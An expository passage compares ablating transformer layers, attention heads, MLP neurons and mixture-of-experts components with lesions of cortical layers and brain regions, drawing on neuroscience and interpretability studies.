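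*Pediatric Migraine Aura Status and Cortical Laminar Necrosis* describes how the band may be widespread after cardiac arrest, or confined to the border zones between the territories of neighbouring arteries when a vessel has narrowed. Only the widespread form resembles removing a layer everywhere. According to the same review, doctors often misuse the term "cortical laminar necrosis" for a wider range of damage that produces a similar signal on a brain scan.

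Experiments on newborn animals show that this kind of injury damages different cortical layers depending on the species, the region and the severity of the injury. *Calretinin and Parvalbumin Trapping of TDP43 and XRCC1 Instructs Neocortical Interneuron Death* describes piglets deprived of oxygen and blood flow, in which the damage followed particular layers in some regions and went through the full thickness of the cortex in others. In one piglet's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, layers 2 to 4 had lost many cells while layers 5 and 6 were mostly normal. *Prominent astrocytic GLAST pathology occurs in newborn human and piglet hypoxic–ischemic encephalopathy* found the most dying cells in layer 3 in piglets. *The Effect of Hypothermia Therapy on Cortical Laminar Disruption following Ischemic Injury* found that in newborn mice, mild injury mainly killed cells in the deeper layers,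 while severe injury killed cells in both deep and superficial layers.

*Hypothermic Protection in Neocortex Is Topographic and Laminar* reports that children who survive oxygen loss around birth may have a lower IQ than their peers and moderate to severe problems with attention, spatial vision, social behaviour and language. Premise 5 would lead us to expect this kind of general impairment, but damage to several brain regions would also cause several disabilities, even if cortical layers had nothing to do with it. *Plasticity in the Neonatal Brain following Hypoxic-Ischaemic Injury* emphasises that oxygen loss at birth does not injure the brain uniformly. In babies born at term, severe cases damage the sensorimotor cortex and the basal ganglia, which lie deep beneath the cortex.

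Statistics on adults have the same problem. In an earlier cohort that *Risk factors for poor prognosis* cites, 151 of 5,548 patients with a cerebral infarction (2.7%) developed laminar necrosis, and 25 of 112 patients with laminar necrosis had a poor outcome. These patients had all had an infarction too, so we cannot tell how much of the harm came from the band of dead cells. Human cases show that damage can follow cortical layers, but they don't show what a person would be like if only one layer were missing.

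### Silencing cells throughout one cortical layer

In mice, geneticists can come much closer to removing one layer across the whole cortex. Krone, Yamagata and colleagues (2021), in *A role for the cortex in sleep-wake regulation*, silenced many of the pyramidal cells in layer 5 across the whole neocortex. These cells have long connections to other parts of the cortex, to the thalamus, and to nuclei deeper in the brain. The targeted cells lacked SNAP25, a protein that nerve cells need to release neurotransmitter when they fire. They still received signals and fired at about their usual rate, but they passed almost nothing on. In this respect the method is closer to zero ablation than to a stroke, because the cells stay in place and only their output disappears.

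The removal affected only about 15 to 30% of the pyramidal cells in layer 5. Many cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, also lacked the protein.

The altered mice spent 13.8 hours a day awake, compared with 10.6 hours for their unaltered littermates, and sometimes stayed awake for several hours at a stretch. They also responded less to lost sleep, which normally strengthens the slow waves of deep sleep. After Krone and colleagues kept the animals awake for six hours, slow-wave activity rose to 181% of its reference level in the controls but only to 137% in the altered mice.

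Other functions survived. In constant darkness, both groups kept a daily rhythm of just under 24 hours, so the body clock was intact. The altered mice weighed about 3 grams less than the controls, but their spontaneous behaviour looked the same. A mouse that behaves normally in its cage can still do badly on a difficult test of vision or memory, but these mice showed no sign of a general breakdown in cortical function.

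Meijer, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical layer 6b mediates state-dependent changes in brain activity*, used the same method on layer 6b, the deepest cortical layer in mice. These mice slept and woke for the usual amounts of time, but their brain rhythms changed. The theta rhythm, which is prominent when a mouse explores, slowed from 7.4 to 5.8 cycles per second while they were awake.

| | Layer 5 silenced | Layer 6b silenced |
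|---|---|---|
| Share of cells | About 15–30% of the layer's pyramidal cells | About 25–40% of the layer's cells in the somatosensory cortex |
| Time awake | About 3 hours a day longer | No detectable difference |
| Rhythms across the cortex | Mostly unchanged, but slower theta in REM sleep | Slower theta when awake and in REM sleep; weaker rhythms in non-REM sleep |
| Cells affected elsewhere | Dentate gyrus | Layer 6a, occasionally layer 5, and some cells below the cortex |

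The two experiments come close to a double dissociation between the amount of sleep and the brain's rhythms. As with other double dissociations, this does not prove that either cortical layer is dedicated to one of them. Both experiments also affected some cells outside the target layer, so other explanations are possible. Krone and colleagues raise the possibility that the dentate gyrus helps register how long an animal has been awake. But the pattern would be hard to explain if all cortical layers contributed in the same way.

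So silencing a cortical layer can have a selective effect on the state of the whole brain, rather than on vision, touch or movement. Whether a removal "cuts across functions" depends on which functions we list. Losing part of layer 5 has a clear effect on sleep, but a researcher who tested only sensory abilities might find no specific effect. Similarly, someone who deletes a transformer layer and compares only grammar with arithmetic could miss a specialised contribution.

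Krone and colleagues also found that a removal spread over the whole cortex can have different effects in different places. The weaker response to lost sleep appeared in recordings from the front of the head but not from the back.

The main limitation is that neither experiment removed a whole cortical layer. The 70% or more of layer 5 pyramidal cells that were not silenced may have kept performing much of the layer's function. The silencing was also chronic, so the rest of the brain had weeks to adapt, whereas an ablated transformer has no such time. A sudden and complete loss of layer 5 could well be catastrophic, but neither experiment tested this.

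### What a regional lesion would be in a transformer

If deleting a transformer layer isn't like a regional lesion, the obvious candidate in the grid for an ablation that is like one is deleting a single token position. An experimenter could set everything GPT-2 small computes at the tenth position to zero, from the first transformer layer to the last. This removes all depths at one place and leaves the thirteen other positions with their own computations.

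Ablating a single position has the shape of a brain lesion, but it would not remove one ability and spare another, such as leaving a model unable to handle grammar but still able to add. In the sentence about the store, the tenth position holds the second "John", so the model loses the evidence that John is the name that appeared twice. In another sentence, it would lose a different word. The nearest parallel is a small lesion in the primary visual cortex, which leaves a blind patch in one part of the visual field. The patient misses whatever is there but can still see and recognise it elsewhere.

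An attention head resembles a cortical region in that its matrices give it something like its own inputs and outputs, and removing it leaves the other 143 heads of GPT-2 small in place. But a head runs at every token position and at only one depth, so it is a thin slice of one layer, whereas a cortical region is a patch that extends through the layers.

The third candidate is a set of neurons that respond selectively to one kind of task. Removing them might produce narrow deficits like those seen after regional brain lesions. But the experimenter would have chosen the neurons by their function, whereas the deficit after a stroke is narrow because neighbouring cells in the cortex often have related functions.

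Neurons in an MLP block have no spatial neighbours. Their numbering is arbitrary, so neuron 100 is no closer to neuron 101 than to neuron 3,000. In premise 3, "side by side" means only that the neurons belong to the same block. The cells in a brain region are close together and, to some degree, have related functions. In a transformer layer, an experimenter can't use position to find a group of neurons with related functions and has to identify them by measurement.

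This supports the guess that a transformer layer is not equivalent to a brain region more strongly than the premises did. No single component is an obvious substitute either. We have to decide whether a "regional lesion" should match the brain in shape, in having separate inputs and outputs, or in the selectivity of its effects, because each criterion would lead us to ablate something different.

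### Whether the column is a unit at all

Neuroscientists disagree about whether cortical columns, which the guess mentions, are functional units. Mountcastle introduced the idea in the 1950s after recording from the somatosensory cortex of cats. Cells stacked vertically responded to one kind of stimulation, and that kind changed abruptly about every half millimetre across the cortex. *The life of the cortical column* recounts how he later came to regard the column as an elementary unit of the entire cortex.

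Horton and Adams (2005) reviewed fifty years of research in *The cortical column* and reached what they called the disappointing conclusion that the column may have no function. Haueis and Margulies sort the difficulties into three groups, the first of which is that columns have no clear edges. Stains that reveal cell bodies show vertical bands but no borders between them. Mountcastle then suggested that strong vertical connections might hold together a much narrower "minicolumn", but later work found that 90% of the synapses connect with cells more than a tenth of a millimetre away from it.

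The second difficulty is that many regions are not organised in columns. In the primary auditory cortex, for example, the maps of sound features often belong to particular cortical layers instead of extending through all of them. The third is variation between animals. Rats and squirrels have cells that are highly selective for the orientation of an edge but lack the orientation columns found in many other mammals. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined had no ocular dominance columns, which group cells by the eye they respond to. In other squirrel monkeys, these columns covered only part of the visual cortex, yet the animals' vision was intact.

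Not everyone accepts Horton and Adams's conclusion. *Columnar connectome* cites a large literature, especially on the visual cortex of monkeys, in support of columns as modular units. It claims only that the cells in a column share a preference, so one stimulus can activate them together, not that they all do the same thing. Haueis and Margulies accept that columnar structures exist in some places but doubt that the column is a building block of the whole cortex. Some researchers who still want such a building block propose the wiring diagram in which input enters at layer 4, which does not need sharp borders.

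We can state the guess about transformer layers without mentioning columns, as removing one cortical layer across the whole sheet. Anatomists can identify cortical layers whether or not columns are real, so the guess can still hold. The dispute does weaken the pairing of columns with token positions, because columns without edges can't be counted as separate items the way tokens can. Horton and Adams also argue that researchers need to describe each region's circuits separately. If those circuits differ a great deal, "one cortical layer everywhere" is more a collection of different parts at the same depth than a single part.

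### Two rival mappings

Neuroscientists who compare networks with the brain more often match a network layer to a whole brain region than to a cortical layer. König and Negrello describe this as the usual practice. Successive network layers then correspond to the successive regions a signal passes through. In vision, these run from V1, the primary visual cortex, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. V1 responds to wavelengths of light and the orientation of edges, while V4 represents colour categories and more complex shapes. If transformer layers correspond to such regions, deleting one is like lesioning a single region rather than removing one cortical layer everywhere.

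Comparing transformer layers with successive brain regions, rather than with cortical layers, captures how they build on one another's results in a fixed order. The stages that Lad and colleagues propose, from joining tokens into words to settling on a prediction, at least loosely resemble a series of regions. But V2 and V4 are visual regions, and hearing and touch have their own, whereas one transformer layer handles every kind of text. Its counterpart would have to be the same stage of every pathway at once, such as all the primary sensory regions together. Removing all of those would affect many abilities, just as removing a cortical layer would, so we cannot use broad damage after deleting a transformer layer to decide which comparison is better.

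The order of brain regions is also less definite than the order of transformer layers. V4 is in the middle of the visual series if we rank regions by what they represent. But Haueis and Margulies discuss an analysis of macaque brain connections in which V4 has a larger share of the possible connections than any other region, so it looks more like a hub than a halfway stage.

In *The Mind's Transformer*, Chen and Sivakumar (2026) took 13 intermediate results from each layer of 21 language models, such as the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and tested how well each explained people's brain activity during language processing. Early attention results within a layer corresponded best to sensory regions, and later MLP results to association regions, which combine information from several sources. If a single transformer layer contains this progression, it is harder to match each layer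 with one brain region. Even a good match does not show that the network and the region compute the same thing.

König and Negrello instead match a token with a cortical column, and one whole transformer layer with the circuit that joins all the cortical layers of that column. Stacked transformer layers then correspond to successive cortical regions. Within a column, they match the value vectors with signals from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3, the keys with connections along the cortical sheet, the queries with feedback to layer 1 from higher regions, and the MLP block with further processing between cortical layers.

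| Mapping | Counterpart of a transformer layer | Counterpart of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| The guess | One cortical layer | Removing that cortical layer from the whole cortex |
| Depth as a series of regions | One brain region | Destroying that region |
| König and Negrello | The full circuit of a column, repeated across a region | Destroying all the columns of that region |

On König and Negrello's proposal, removing one cortical layer everywhere corresponds to disabling one operation in every transformer layer. Without cortical layer 4, for instance, the column would lose its main route for values. The matching ablation would set the value vectors of every attention head in the model to zero, so no information could pass between token positions. At the end of the sentence about the store, the model could use only the word "to" and its position, and none of the names in the text. But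 deleting one transformer layer from the middle of the stack leaves most predictions unchanged. If they are right, removing a transformer layer is much less severe than removing one cortical layer everywhere, so the guess is a poor match.

They also call their assignment of functions to cortical layers speculative and expect some of it to be wrong. They match one stack of the original translation transformer with the upper cortical layers and the other with the deeper ones, but most language models have only one stack. Higher regions of the cortex also send feedback to lower ones during processing, and a forward pass has no such feedback. Inputs from the thalamus make up only 10 to 15% of the synapses on the cells that receive them, so most of the input to these cells comes from within the cortex. The proposal also relies more on the column than the guess does, because it treats the column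 as a repeated module with its own complete circuit.

König and Negrello make predictions that physiologists could test. Cells in one column should respond alike to simple stimuli but differently to rich, natural scenes, as several attention heads might respond differently to the same text. A change of context should affect layers 2, 3 and 5 more than layer 4. Results that matched these predictions could support the idea that a column works like a transformer layer, which would be indirect evidence against pairing a transformer layer with a single cortical layer.

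### What to expect if the comparison holds

If deleting a transformer layer is like removing one cortical layer everywhere, most deletions should affect performance on many kinds of text, and few should impair only one ability. The results of deleting transformer layers mostly fit this prediction, though the layers that matter for mathematics in Qwen and Llama may be exceptions. But we would expect the same results if a transformer layer corresponded to one stage of every sensory pathway, or if it served all tasks for some other reason. Broad deficits are therefore weak evidence for the cortical-layer comparison.

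The comparison also suggests that different transformer layers should make different kinds of contribution, as cortical layers 5 and 6b appear to. The first transformer layer does differ markedly from the middle ones, but experimenters can swap neighbouring middle layers with little harm. Nobody can try this in a cortex, but cortical layers contain different cells with different connections, so there is no reason to expect that one could replace another. The comparison therefore probably makes the middle transformer layers look more specialised than they are. It also makes a single transformer layer seem like a larger share of the whole than it is, since the cortex has about six layers and Mistral-Large has 88.

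An experimenter could match the mouse study more closely by making the removal incomplete there too. In GPT-2 small, silencing 15 to 30% of the neurons in one transformer layer means replacing the outputs of about 460 to 920 of its 3,072 neurons at every token position. She could repeat this with many random selections, then delete the whole MLP block and compare the losses across a wide range of tasks. If the partial removals caused narrow deficits and the full removal caused a broad one, the selective effects in the mice might be due to the cells that Krone and colleagues left working. If even the full removal caused a narrow deficit, that would be evidence against premise 3 for that layer, because its neurons would not be serving all the tasks that pass through it.

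## Attention heads, MLP blocks and single neurons as parts

Deleting a transformer layer removes many components at once, so an experimenter cannot tell from the result which of them mattered. Attention heads are much smaller and have two advantages as candidates for functional parts: she can remove one head's term from the residual stream without changing the other heads in the same layer, and she can test the two operations in the head's computation separately.

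### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of which tokens to take information from is completely separable from what the head takes. At position i, the head first gives every position j up to and including i a score:

score(i,j) = x(i) · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · x(j)ᵀ

After scaling, the softmax function turns these scores into the attention weights a(i,j). The query-key circuit computes these weights and so determines which positions the head attends to. What the head copies from position j is determined by the value-output circuit, x(j) · W_V · W_O. Once the attention weight is fixed, position j's contribution depends only on the vector at j.

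Suppose a head at the end of the sentence about Mary and John puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary", 0.05 on each of the two occurrences of "John", and the rest on other words. Its value-output circuit raises a name's logit by twice the attention that name receives, so the head adds 1.6 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.2 to that of "John". An experimenter can damage the query-key circuit alone by spreading the attention evenly over all fourteen tokens. The head then adds 0.14 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.29 to that of "John", which appears twice, so the wrong name gets a slightly larger increase. If she instead reverses the sign of the value-output circuit, the head still attends mostly to "Mary" but lowers that name's logit by 1.6.

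Both failures occur in the same head but have different causes, and zeroing the whole head would not distinguish them. Neither circuit can affect the model without the other, so it makes sense to treat them as two working parts of one component.

Each attention head in GPT-2 small can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. The 12 heads in one layer could therefore write to subspaces that don't overlap, which together would use all 768 dimensions. All 144 heads would need 9,216 dimensions to avoid overlapping, so heads in different layers must share dimensions.

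### An induction head at work

The induction head is the clearest case of an attention head with an identifiable function. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two properties, which are tested on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to. Random tokens are a good test because the model can't use what it learned about English to predict them.

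After the text "The cat sat. The cat", the likely next word is "sat". The induction head that predicts it depends on a head in an earlier layer, which attends from each position to the one before it and copies the previous token's identity into the current position.

| Position | Token | Added by the earlier head | Does the addition match "cat"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | nothing useful | no |
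| 2 | cat | "The" came before | no |
| 3 | sat | "cat" came before | yes |
| 4 | . | "sat" came before | no |
| 5 | The | "." came before | no |
| 6 | cat | "The" came before | no |

At position 6, the induction head's query matches keys for tokens that came after "cat". The keys contain the information the earlier head added, so the best match is position 3. The value-output circuit then copies the token at position 3, which raises the logit of "sat". This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

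The two heads have to be in different layers. Heads in the same layer all read the same input, so none can use another's output. Accordingly, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but not in models with one.

Olsson and colleagues also argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measure this by comparing the model's error at the 500th and 50th tokens. They studied 34 transformers and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large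 models is correlational.

They observed that the same heads also take part in more abstract kinds of pattern completion. The definition identifies heads by what they do on one artificial test, so "induction head" may be too narrow a description of their behavior on ordinary text.

### The head or the pair

If we ablate the earlier head, the induction head still copies whatever it attends to, but it no longer attends to the right position. If we ablate the induction head, the information about preceding tokens stays in the residual stream, but nothing uses it to continue the sequence. Either ablation can abolish the model's ability to repeat sequences, so an experimenter who relied on the usual lesion reasoning would call each head "the head that repeats sequences".

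Cummins's account describes the pair of heads better. The pair has the capacity to continue a repeated sequence, and each head contributes a simpler capacity. One marks each token with the token before it, and the other finds a token whose mark matches the current token and copies it. The pair and the individual heads are therefore functional parts at two levels, like an assembly line and its workers.

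To test whether two heads really form a pair, we can measure how strongly the later one reads what the earlier one writes. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one component by the input weights of the other, and call the product virtual weights. For an induction head, the relevant product is

W_V · W_O (earlier head) · W_K (induction head)

If it is close to zero, the earlier head's output hardly reaches the induction head's keys. An experimenter can also cut only this connection by computing the induction head's keys as if the earlier head had written nothing, while every other component still receives the earlier head's output.

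The earlier head may also serve other components. A record of which token came before is useful for many purposes, such as recognising a name made of several tokens. The head would then belong to several overlapping groups, and removing it would damage all of them. A larger model may also have several heads of each kind, so the "pair" could be more than two heads.

### Early pruning studies

Two studies from 2019 showed that trained transformers can still work after many of their heads are removed. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set heads to zero in an English-French translation model and in BERT, an early Google language model, without retraining either. When they removed the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder one at a time, only eight removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four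 of those improved it.

The other 88 heads could not all be removed together without harming performance. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole model in order of estimated importance, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and about 40% of BERT's, before performance dropped sharply. Most layers still worked well with a single head, but leaving only one head in the last layer of decoder-to-encoder attention lowered the translation model's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, by at least 13.5 points from about 36.

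Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share. They first identified heads with three kinds of role in a translation encoder:

- Positional heads attend to the neighbouring token.
- Syntactic heads attend to grammatically related words. The best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common distance.
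- One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence.

Voita et al. (2019) gave each attention head in a trained translation model a gate that could switch it off, then continued training with a penalty for every open gate. An English-Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU with 10 of its 48 encoder heads left, and the heads with recognisable roles were pruned last.

Voita and colleagues let the encoder's weights change during pruning, which probably explains much of the difference from Michel and colleagues' results. As pruning removed heads, the remaining ones took over some of their functions, and positional heads also began to track syntax. This resembles a patient's recovery through practice more than the immediate effect of a lesion. The results show how few heads an encoder can learn to work with, but the original encoder may have relied on many more.

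### Causal head gating

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) also puts a gate on every head but leaves the model's weights fixed. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. The method adjusts all the gates together to improve the model's predictions on a chosen task, so it measures each head while other heads are also partly or fully off.

Good predictions alone do not determine every gate. If a head makes no difference to the task, its gate could end up anywhere. They therefore fit the gates a second and third time from the same starting point, minimising

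loss = −Σ log P(correct text) − λ · Σ s(gate)

where s increases as a gate opens. With a positive λ, the second term pushes gates towards 1, giving a set of values G⁺. With a negative λ, it pushes them towards 0, giving G⁻. The push is weak, so a head that matters should resist it.

| Class of head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
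| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

For instance, a head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.10 scores 0.10 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and about 0.86 for irrelevance. The head stays on when the method favours open gates and turns off when the method favours closed ones, with little effect on the task either way.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. On grammar questions, about 26% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation and 63% did so for irrelevance, and the results for commonsense questions were similar. Mathematics used more of the model, with 53% of heads facilitating and 39% irrelevant. When they switched off heads in order of their scores, performance changed as expected for each class. This check is limited because they kept the other gates at the values they had just fitted.

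They fitted the gates ten times for each task, with a different random seed each time. The next table shows how often heads in Llama-3.1-8B kept their class.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten runs | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Commonsense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
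| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

If each run labelled a random quarter of the heads as facilitating, about one head in a million would be facilitating in all ten runs, and 94% would be facilitating in at least one. The real heads are more consistent, especially in mathematics, but most of them do not keep the same class in every run.

Redundancy is a plausible explanation. If either of two heads is enough for a task, one run may keep the first and close the second, while another does the opposite. The method pushes gates towards closing when it measures facilitation, which encourages such choices and so causes some of the instability in facilitation. It does not apply that push when it measures interference, yet interfering heads were even less consistent. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task,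 and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

A model can learn a task from examples or from a written instruction, and Nam and colleagues also used gates to separate these two abilities. They fitted gates that kept one ability and destroyed the other on five word tasks, then tested the gates on a sixth, turning singular words into plurals. With gates meant to keep learning from examples, accuracy fell only from 98% to 92% when the model saw examples, but to 0% when it received an instruction. With gates meant to keep instruction following, accuracy fell to 0% with examples and to 21% with an instruction.

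When the gates were meant to preserve the ability to use instructions, it largely survived on three of the six tasks. The ability to use examples largely survived on four when it was the one to be preserved. The gates were chosen to produce a dissociation, so finding one is less surprising than it would be after a stroke. Still, the gates often worked on a task left out of the search, so the two abilities probably depend on partly different sets of heads.

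### Several jobs for one head, several heads for one job

A head can do several jobs because its query-key circuit may respond to more than one kind of match. Suppose that its score is a sum of two terms:

score(i,j) = (verb at i) × (subject at j) + (closing bracket at i) × (opening bracket at j)

The second term is always zero in text without brackets, so there we would call this a subject-finding head, but in computer code it would look like a bracket-matching head. Removing it would impair both abilities, though the head is all they have in common.

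A single attention head can have more than one function. Some of the heads that Voita and colleagues studied followed more than one grammatical relation, even before much pruning. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, cite work by Janiak and colleagues in which one head of a four-layer transformer served different functions in different contexts.

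Several heads can also share one function. Voita and colleagues found more than one head for the same grammatical relation, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names when the main ones are missing. If five heads each add 0.2 to the logit of the right answer, removing any one of them lowers that logit by only 0.2, even without self-repair, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time might dismiss all five as unimportant.

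Selective effects are easier to find when researchers ablate a chosen group of heads. Kadem and Zheng describe a method by Basile and colleagues (2025) that labels each head by the words its output favours. Ablating the heads associated with countries reduced accuracy on geography questions but not on other categories. Suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic output by 34 to 51%, much more than suppressing heads chosen at random. These results are good evidence that some groups of heads are selective, but they don't show that each head in the group has only one function.

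### MLP blocks and neurons

An MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons, each of which contributes its activation times its output vector. *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) likens neurons to attention heads in this respect, and an experimenter can remove a neuron as cleanly as a head.

An MLP block is usually too coarse a unit because it combines the contributions of thousands of neurons, which may oppose one another. Suppose three neurons change the logit of "Mary" by +2.0, −1.5 and +0.3. Together they add 0.8, so deleting all three appears to matter less than deleting only the first. And if deleting a block harms both arithmetic and grammar, the block may contain separate neurons for each.

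A single neuron is often too small a unit to treat as a functional part. Its output can be so small that removing it has no measurable effect, and it may respond to several unrelated things because of superposition. Neurons also have less room than heads to write in separate directions in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons writing to 768 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all point in independent directions, and several neurons may write partly the same thing.

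Some neurons are exceptions, such as the one or two that dominated each model's true-or-false verdicts in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments. Elhage and colleagues describe neurons whose output vector points almost opposite to their input vector, which may erase information. If such a neuron has an input vector v of length 1 and an output vector −v, and the residual stream has a component of 3 along v, the neuron adds −3v and cancels it. Erasing whatever lies along v is a simple, definite job, but it would not show up as a preference for grammar or arithmetic.

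### Slices and strips

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 MLP blocks of 18,944 neurons each, so testing every neuron individually would take more than half a million ablations. An experimenter might instead divide each block into eight slices of 2,368 consecutively numbered neurons. This would leave 224 slices to test, each large enough for its removal to have a measurable effect.

The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so a different numbering would put different neurons in slice 3. If a task depends on ten neurons scattered at random through the block, the chance that they all fall in the same slice is about one in 134 million. If removing a slice impairs the task, the slice contains something that matters, but its boundaries are not evidence of how the model is organised. Slices are useful for narrowing down a search if the experimenter then looks inside them.

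Arbitrary pieces can also serve as a sample of a larger component. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) studied three image models that draw a box around each object and name it. They zeroed random strips of 32 weights in the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, removing between 5% and 50% of each kind of matrix. They repeated every test with 100 random selections, so the average describes the type of attention block rather than any particular strip.

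In the oldest model, DETR, removing half of the weights from the encoder's self-attention reduced the score for placing boxes by 39 percentage points and the score for naming objects by 29. Doing the same to the decoder's self-attention had little effect. Damaging the encoder reduced performance about half as much in a later model, Deformable DETR, and only slightly in the newest, DINO. A type of component that is essential in one model can therefore be nearly dispensable in another.

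Damaging attention affected box placement and object naming somewhat differently. When Hütten and colleagues damaged the attention from decoder to encoder in DETR, placement steadily worsened, by 26 points at the highest level of damage, while naming stayed largely intact until half of the weights were removed. In DINO, similar damage made placement worse and naming slightly better. A difference in difficulty could explain why one score fell faster than the other, but not why naming improved in DINO. However, the experiments damaged a whole type of attention block, so they don't identify which heads are responsible.

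### Experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the architecture itself divides the MLP block into alternative MLPs, called experts. A small router scores them for each token and chooses those with the highest scores:

output = Σ r(e) · MLP_e(x′), summed over the chosen experts e

The router's weights r(e) determine how much each chosen expert contributes. If a layer has eight experts and the router chooses two, there are 28 possible pairs. Each layer has its own experts, so in a model with 32 such layers, every token passes through 64 of the 256 experts, and no expert handles a token alone.

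Routing makes an expert a better candidate for a functional part than a slice of neurons. An expert's neurons are switched in and out together, they learn only from the tokens routed to them, and renumbering the experts leaves each one's contents intact. But the router works on one token position at a time, and it may send punctuation to one expert and the beginnings of words to another rather than separating grammar from arithmetic. Engineers also commonly add a training penalty that encourages equal use of the experts, so a frequent kind of token may have to be divided among several experts even if one could have handled it.

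Routing records show which expert a token used, but not what the expert contributed. Two experts could receive very different tokens and perform nearly the same computation on them. To find out what an expert contributes, we have to remove it, which we can do in two ways. Suppose the router gives expert 1 a weight of 0.7 and expert 2 a weight of 0.3. We can measure how much the model relied on expert 1 by setting its output to zero, so that its 0.7 share is lost. Or we can measure how well another expert can replace it by barring it from selection, so that the router sends the token to the third-ranked expert in its place. Researchers who ablate experts to imitate aphasia also have to choose between these methods.

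### Heads, neurons and experts under the four tests

| Candidate | Causal contribution | Selectivity | Separability | Independence of notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Often small when removed alone | Sometimes, but many heads have several jobs | Partial: its two circuits depend on each other | Passes |
| Induction pair | Strong in small models | Clear on repeated sequences, less so on ordinary text | Passes if the connection between the heads is strong | Passes |
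| MLP block | Usually passes | Rarely shown | Fails | Passes |
| Single neuron | Usually tiny, with striking exceptions | Often responds to unrelated things | Does not apply | Passes |
| Slice of neurons | Depends on its contents | Accidental | Fails | Fails |
| Expert | Passes for the tokens it receives | Selective use; selective effects need testing | Fails, despite the shared router | Passes |

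Of the components that every transformer has, the attention head comes closest to a functional part, mainly because we can state what it reads, which tokens it attends to and what it writes. The instability that Nam and colleagues found is a serious objection to giving each head a permanent label such as "facilitates grammar". It is a weaker objection to descriptions like "copies the token it attends to", which can remain true whether or not the rest of the model depends on the copy.

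MLP blocks, slices and experts fail the test of separability because of the architecture, regardless of training. Neurons in the same block have no connections to one another. They all take the same vector as input and add to the same sum, so one neuron can influence another only if the second is in a later layer. Any group of MLP neurons that interact strongly with one another must therefore span multiple transformer layers, so no architectural component within a single layer can contain it.

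## Sets of neurons that serve one kind of task

MLP neurons can influence one another only across layers, so researchers looking for a group that works together have to pick its members from throughout the model. They can choose neurons by what they respond to, or by how changing them affects the output. Neuroscientists similarly look for functional networks, which are sets of brain regions, often far apart, that work on the same kind of task.

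### From brain scans to language models

The regions that process language are in slightly different places in different people, so neuroscientists locate them in each person with a functional localiser. A volunteer in a scanner reads ordinary sentences and lists of made-up words. Both involve looking at letters, so visual regions respond about equally to the two. The regions that respond more strongly to the sentences form that person's language network, which lies mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. The scan can't show whether language depends on these regions. Evidence for that comes from people with damage confined to the language network, who have severe difficulty with language but can largely still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs.

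AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same contrast to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the vector leaving each transformer layer. Every coordinate of that vector counted as a separate unit, so a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates has 131,072 units. For each unit they computed a t-value, which compares the difference between the two averages with how much the unit varies:

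t = (mean on sentences − mean on non-words) / √(variance on sentences/240 + variance on non-words/240)

Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each. Its t-value is about 4.4. This model's "language units" are the 1% of units with the highest t-values, about 1,300 in total. They are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, so they mostly fail the test of notation. Setting one to zero after a given layer erases everything earlier components wrote to it, though later layers can write to it again.

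AlKhamissi and colleagues then ablated the language units of ten models. Given the words "The quick brown fox", the intact models continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral 7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but with the same number of random units ablated, it still finished the sentence correctly. On three collections of language tests, ablating 0.125% of the units, chosen by t-value, markedly lowered scores, while ablating random units made little difference.

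The language units also responded to new material much as the brain's language network does. They responded most strongly to sentences and less strongly to scrambled sentences, strings of made-up words, equations and computer code.

These results show that the units respond selectively to language, but not that removing them impairs only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units cannot understand its input, so it fails any task presented in words. A person with damage to the language network may still be able to add, but a model that answers "foolfool" has probably lost much more than grammar.

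### Outliers

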